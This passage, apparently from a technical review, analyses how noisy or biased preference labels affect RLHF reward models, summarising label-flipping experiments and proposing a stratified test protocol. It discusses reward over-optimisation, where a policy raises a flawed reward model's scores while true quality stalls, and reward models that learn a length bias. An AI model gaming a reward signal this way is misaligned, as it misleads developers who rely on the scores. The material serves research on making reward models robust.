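Single ratings are easier to collect, since a product can record clicks and likes without asking users to compare responses. But comparisons could simplify CleanRM. If raters ignore the order of the responses, ρ₋(a, b) equals ρ₊(b, a), so a network with one output could supply both flip rates by processing each pair in both orders. Pan and colleagues leave comparisons to future work, and the variance problem may be worse for comparisons if flip rates approach one half near ties.

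The downstream results do not depend on R². Pan and colleagues used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash judged whether the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests were safe. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, 79.4% of answers were safe with CleanRM, 72.7% with SelectiveRM and 66.5% with plain training. Correcting the labels therefore improved the language model's behaviour as well as the reward model's predictions, though the noise was artificial and the labels were fairly clear-cut.

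### Matching the method to the audit

| What the audit finds | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Errors about equal in both directions and below one half | Train on all recorded labels | Margins shrink unevenly |
| Errors favour one kind of response, and only the order of scores matters | Relabel clear comparisons and have experts label a random sample of the rest | Experts share the raters' bias |
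| Flip rates vary but sum to well below 1, and the sizes of the scores matter | Correct the loss, using clean labels to estimate the rates | Wrong rates distort the margins |
| Scattered labels contradict those of similar comparisons | Filter them out | Legitimate minority votes disappear |
| Most raters are wrong on a recognisable group | Have experts relabel that group | Similar cases outside the group go unnoticed |

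## Testing a reward model with deliberately flipped labels

Before relying on any of these methods, a developer can measure how much the errors found in an audit would harm a reward model. In the usual test, researchers take comparisons with known labels, flip some of the labels on purpose, train a reward model on the result and score it on comparisons with correct labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard version, in which researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed share of the pairs, picked at random.

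Errors in the original labels distort the test. If a share ρ of the labels is already wrong and the researchers then flip a share q of the labels at random, the share of wrong labels becomes ρ + q(1 − 2ρ). For example, flipping 30% of a dataset in which 20% of labels are wrong makes 38% of them wrong. Errors in the test-set labels make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. If 20% of those labels are wrong at random, a 10-point fall in true accuracy looks like a 6-point fall.

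### The same flip rate in four patterns

Suppose the correct label always marks the better response, and the better response is the shorter one in half of all comparisons. Each pattern in the table flips 35% of the labels.

| Which labels flip | Bounded-noise condition | Comparisons with a wrong majority |
|---|---|---:|
| 35% everywhere | Holds | 0% |
| 49% in the closer half, 21% in the rest | Holds | 0% |
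| All labels in the closest 35% | Fails | 35% |
| 60% where the shorter response is better, 10% where the longer one is | Holds | 50% |

Flipping labels uniformly at a rate below one half cannot reverse any majority, so with enough data it does not reduce a reward model's accuracy. It does weaken the signal. With 30% of labels flipped, a dataset is at most as informative as (1 − 0.6)² = 16% of the same data with its original labels, so this test largely measures whether the developer had more data than the model needed. The length pattern has the same average flip rate and also meets the bounded-noise condition, but a reward model that fits those votes always picks the longer response, which is correct half the time.

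### Uniform flips: steady accuracy, shrinking scores

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance held up until 30–40% of labels were flipped. At 30%, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy.

Those percentages understate the loss, because guessing is right half the time. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 78.9% of it leaves about 55%, which erases about three quarters of its lead over guessing. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues found that 10% to 25% of that dataset was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, so the loss of signal alone probably doesn't explain the fall. The model may also have memorised some of the flipped labels.

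The predicted probabilities changed more consistently than the accuracy did. As the flip rate rose, they moved closer to one half for every dataset and model size. This matches the formula for the noisy posterior. With 30% of labels flipped, a probability p becomes 0.3 + 0.4p, so even a unanimous preference looks like a 70:30 split.

This drift can make calibration appear to improve. Shen and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, the error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. Suppose a model is 98% confident and right 80% of the time, so the gap is 0.18. If flips reduce its confidence to 70% and its accuracy to 78%, the gap is only 0.08, although the model is less accurate and now underconfident. Shen and colleagues point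 out that a model can get a perfect calibration error by always predicting the average label. When each pair appears in both orders, that average is one half, so a model that has learned nothing can get a perfect calibration error by predicting one half for every pair.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) also found that flipping labels reduced score differences more than accuracy, in this case on HH-RLHF. The accuracy of a small model, DeBERTa, fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and stayed above 61% with 30% flipped. But its average score difference between chosen and rejected responses halved at a flip rate of 16%, and that of a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, halved at 33%. If a model fitted the vote shares exactly, its average score difference would halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower, so Gemma was probably fitting some individual labels.

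Wu tested the models against the dataset's own labels, which participants in another part of the study agreed with only 56.1% of the time. The accuracies are therefore a poor measure of how often the models were right. A more useful warning is the correlation between score and length, which rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. Flipping half the labels leaves pure noise, yet the reward model trained on them still tended to score longer responses higher.

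### Flips on close comparisons

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compared uniform label flips with two kinds that become rarer as the margin between the two responses' scores grows. The first of these followed the Bradley-Terry formula with the margin divided by a constant, and the second added normally distributed errors to the scores. An 11-billion-parameter reward model defined the correct labels. The researchers tuned each kind of noise to the same overall flip rates, trained language models with DPO, and measured how often the reward model preferred the trained models' responses to the starting model's.

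At equal flip rates, the three kinds of noise did similar harm. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the flip rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the flip rate was above 40%. This steeper decline fits the 1/(1 − 2f)² rule, under which moving from 40% to 45% multiplies the number of labels needed by four, as much as moving from 0% to 25%.

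These results suggest that errors on close comparisons are no more harmful than other errors if every flip rate stays below one half, as it did for all three kinds of noise. But the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference. To reach an overall rate of 40% on summaries, Gao and colleagues divided the margin by 3.9, which gives flip rates of 44% at a margin of 1 and 26% at a margin of 4, not far from uniform. At an overall rate of 20%, the corresponding rates are 25% and 1%, a much sharper contrast, but noise at that level did little damage.

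Aouad and colleagues also drew Bradley-Terry labels for their scaling study, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. Such labels meet the bounded-noise condition except at exact ties. The achievable reward still followed the growth curve described earlier, but less closely, with R² falling from 0.992 to 0.951 for the smallest reward model under best-of-n selection. This drop does not measure how much the noise reduced the reward. The researchers picked the best n for each model using the true rewards, which a developer would not have.

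Wu flipped the labels on either the 30% of HH-RLHF pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. HH-RLHF does not record true margins, so a model must have estimated them. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are far more damaging than the same number on clear ones, but this does not follow for ordinary rater errors. A rater who is unsure about a close comparison still gets it right about half the time, whereas the flipped labels were wrong every time, which breaks the bounded-noise condition. Pairs with small estimated margins may also include many that are hard to judge but not close.

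### A noise filter that fails near the boundary

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots from comparisons of short clips. A program labelled the comparisons by the clips' true reward, and the researchers then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in several patterns. Their margin-dependent noise flips the label of every pair that the current reward model scores nearly equally, so its flip rate on those pairs is also 1.

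The table gives the final reward on a running task, averaged over five runs. RIME, an algorithm designed for noisy labels, keeps labels that agree with its reward model's predictions and discards or flips the others. PEBBLE and RUNE have no such filter.

| Algorithm | Uniform, 30% | Margin, 30% | Uniform, 40% | Margin, 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RIME | 473 | 182 | 309 | 2 |
| PEBBLE | 466 | 322 | 234 | 188 |
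| RUNE | 456 | 413 | 296 | 211 |

RIME's performance collapsed under margin-dependent noise, while that of the simpler algorithms fell much less. This is probably because the reward model predicts about 50:50 near a tie, so a wrong label contradicts the prediction no more than a correct one does and passes the filter. On a walking task, however, RIME did better with margin-dependent flips than with uniform ones at rates up to 30%. Results varied widely between runs, so only the largest differences are reliable. Still, a developer who had tested RIME only with uniform flips would not have expected the collapse.

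### Flips that follow a feature or come from a model

Li and colleagues also tied flips to features of the clips, such as how similar two clips were or how much their joint forces differed. Across three tasks with RIME, the patterned noise gave a lower reward than uniform noise in 83% of cases when 10% of labels were flipped, but in only 46% when 20% were flipped. Noise tied to joint forces was often easier to handle than uniform noise, and the researchers suggest that its regular pattern helps the filter find it. The flips that Xu and colleagues injected to test FA-DPO also followed a regular pattern.

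*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives another reason to choose the pattern of flips carefully. One setting of its method reversed between 27% and 85% of the flipped labels, with higher shares when the flips were more clear-cut. A test that flips labels on clear comparisons will therefore make a correction method look better than it would on close ones.

Among Li and colleagues' patterns, only the one they call adversarial depends on which clip is truly better. It flips the label on every pair where the reward model's prediction is already close to the wrong answer. So none of the patterns reproduces raters who favour long or polished responses, whose errors can reverse a majority while still meeting the bounded-noise condition.

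When a language model acts as the rater, its labels contain errors without any deliberate flipping. Li and colleagues used vision-language models of three sizes to compare images from two tasks, and discarded pairs that the model judged to be no different. On the easier task, balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model chose wrongly 45.8% of the time. The resulting policy scored −201, while uniform flips at the same rate led to a score of −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on similar images, so the result supports the view that errors on close comparisons do less harm than their number suggests. With the larger models, which erred on 7.0% and 0.8% of pairs, uniform flips gave the better result, but those are single runs.

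The other task, moving a football into a goal, was harder for the models to judge. In one example, the ball was already in the goal but the model reported it as out of view. Error rates ran from 30% to 46%, and no policy solved the task with either kind of noise. Li and colleagues did not measure flip rates for individual pairs, so their results don't show whether a model's errors meet the bounded-noise condition on either task.

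### Corrupted labels that rarely reverse a preference

A high corruption rate does not necessarily mean a high flip rate. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 labels that grade each preference from −3 to +3. They corrupted the labels with shift noise, which moves a label one grade up or down with equal probability, or random noise, which replaces it with any of the seven grades. They tested the models on the RewardBench and RM-Bench benchmarks. The table's reversals column follows from the noise definitions.

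| Labels corrupted | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| Shift, 50% | 0% | 82.9% | 66.9% |
| Shift, 100% | 0% | 84.6% | 64.7% |
| Random, 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| Random, 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| Random, 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| Random, 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Shifting every label by one grade did almost no harm, but a one-grade shift can at most turn a slight preference into a tie. It can't reverse a preference, so this result has no bearing on a bound on flip rates. The shifts are random in direction and mostly cancel out, although Afsharrad and colleagues call them systematic. Raters who favoured long responses would shift every grade the same way. The random noise is closer to uniform flips, and accuracy declined gradually as that noise increased, which is what the theory predicts.

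Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how large a model's mistakes were. When an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked two RewardBench responses wrongly, its scores differed by 3.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for their own model. The size of these errors is worth checking, but their method limits the scale of its scores and the ordinary loss does not, so the comparison is fair only after dividing by each model's typical score difference.

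### From the reward model to the policy

Accuracy on pairs can fail to reveal damage that appears when a language model optimises the scores. For each of 200 prompts, Wu had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses, then scored the choices with the model trained on unflipped labels. When half of the labels were flipped, the chosen responses scored no higher than random picks. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on those labels, gave its chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

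Smaller amounts of noise can also matter. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% label noise to the reward model's training data lowered the true reward for every algorithm tested. But when Nishimori and colleagues flipped 40% of labels in Anthropic's preference data, the win rate of a model trained with DPO fell only from 84.5% to 79.6%. Both studies tested random noise, so they are weak evidence about the effects of biased raters.

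### A test protocol

A useful test starts with labels the developer trusts. These can come from experts or, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, from a strong reward model whose preferences are treated as correct. A reward model is cheaper and can label any number of comparisons, but the test then treats its mistakes as correct. The developer should not add the audited errors to the original noisy labels, because those already contain errors. If 20% of the original labels are wrong, flipping a random 20% of them all would make 32% wrong.

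Next, the developer flips labels at the audited rates, separately for each stratum and each direction of error. Suppose the audit (see the section on estimating flip rates) gave these figures, with the shorter response better in half of each stratum:

| Stratum | Share of data | Flip rate, shorter is better | Flip rate, longer is better |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Close | 15% | 45% | 35% |
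| Long documents | 5% | 80% | 0% |

Overall, 14% of labels are wrong. The developer trains one reward model on the clean labels, one on labels with the audited error pattern, and one on labels with 14% uniform flips. If the correct labels are deterministic and the models fit the majorities, the audited pattern lowers overall accuracy by only 2.5 points, but it lowers accuracy on long documents from 100% to 50%. Uniform flips reverse no majority, so a test that used only them would not reveal this drop.

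If an audit finds that a stratum mixes easy comparisons with ones that most raters get wrong, the test should reproduce that mixture instead of applying the stratum's average error rate to every comparison. Each condition also needs several training runs. In Afsharrad and colleagues' results, the model trained with every label shifted scored higher on RewardBench than the one trained on clean labels, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

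The developer should then measure accuracy in each stratum on expert-labelled test comparisons. With 300 comparisons in a stratum, a fall from 80% to 70% can be distinguished from sampling error. For calibration, the developer should record whether the model is over- or underconfident in each stratum, since a single calibration error figure can improve as the model gets worse. For score size, the developer divides the model's average score difference in each stratum by the clean model's. The ratio should be about the same in every stratum, because a weaker Kullback–Leibler penalty can compensate only for uniform shrinkage.

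Finally, the developer trains or selects a policy with each reward model and has experts, or a reward model trained on other data, judge its responses. The developer should do this at several strengths of optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) set a precedent by testing reward models trained with 25% and 35% label noise under both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, in one case for 10,000 steps.

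The following results are signs of failure:

- Accuracy in one stratum falls sharply while overall accuracy barely moves.
- Accuracy in a stratum drops below 50%, which suggests that the model has learned the raters' bias and that more labels from them will not help.
- The audited pattern does clearly more harm than uniform flips at the same rate.
- Scores shrink much more in some strata than in others.
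- Scores follow length or formatting more closely than the clean model's do.
- The reward model's scores keep rising during optimisation while independent judgements level off or fall.
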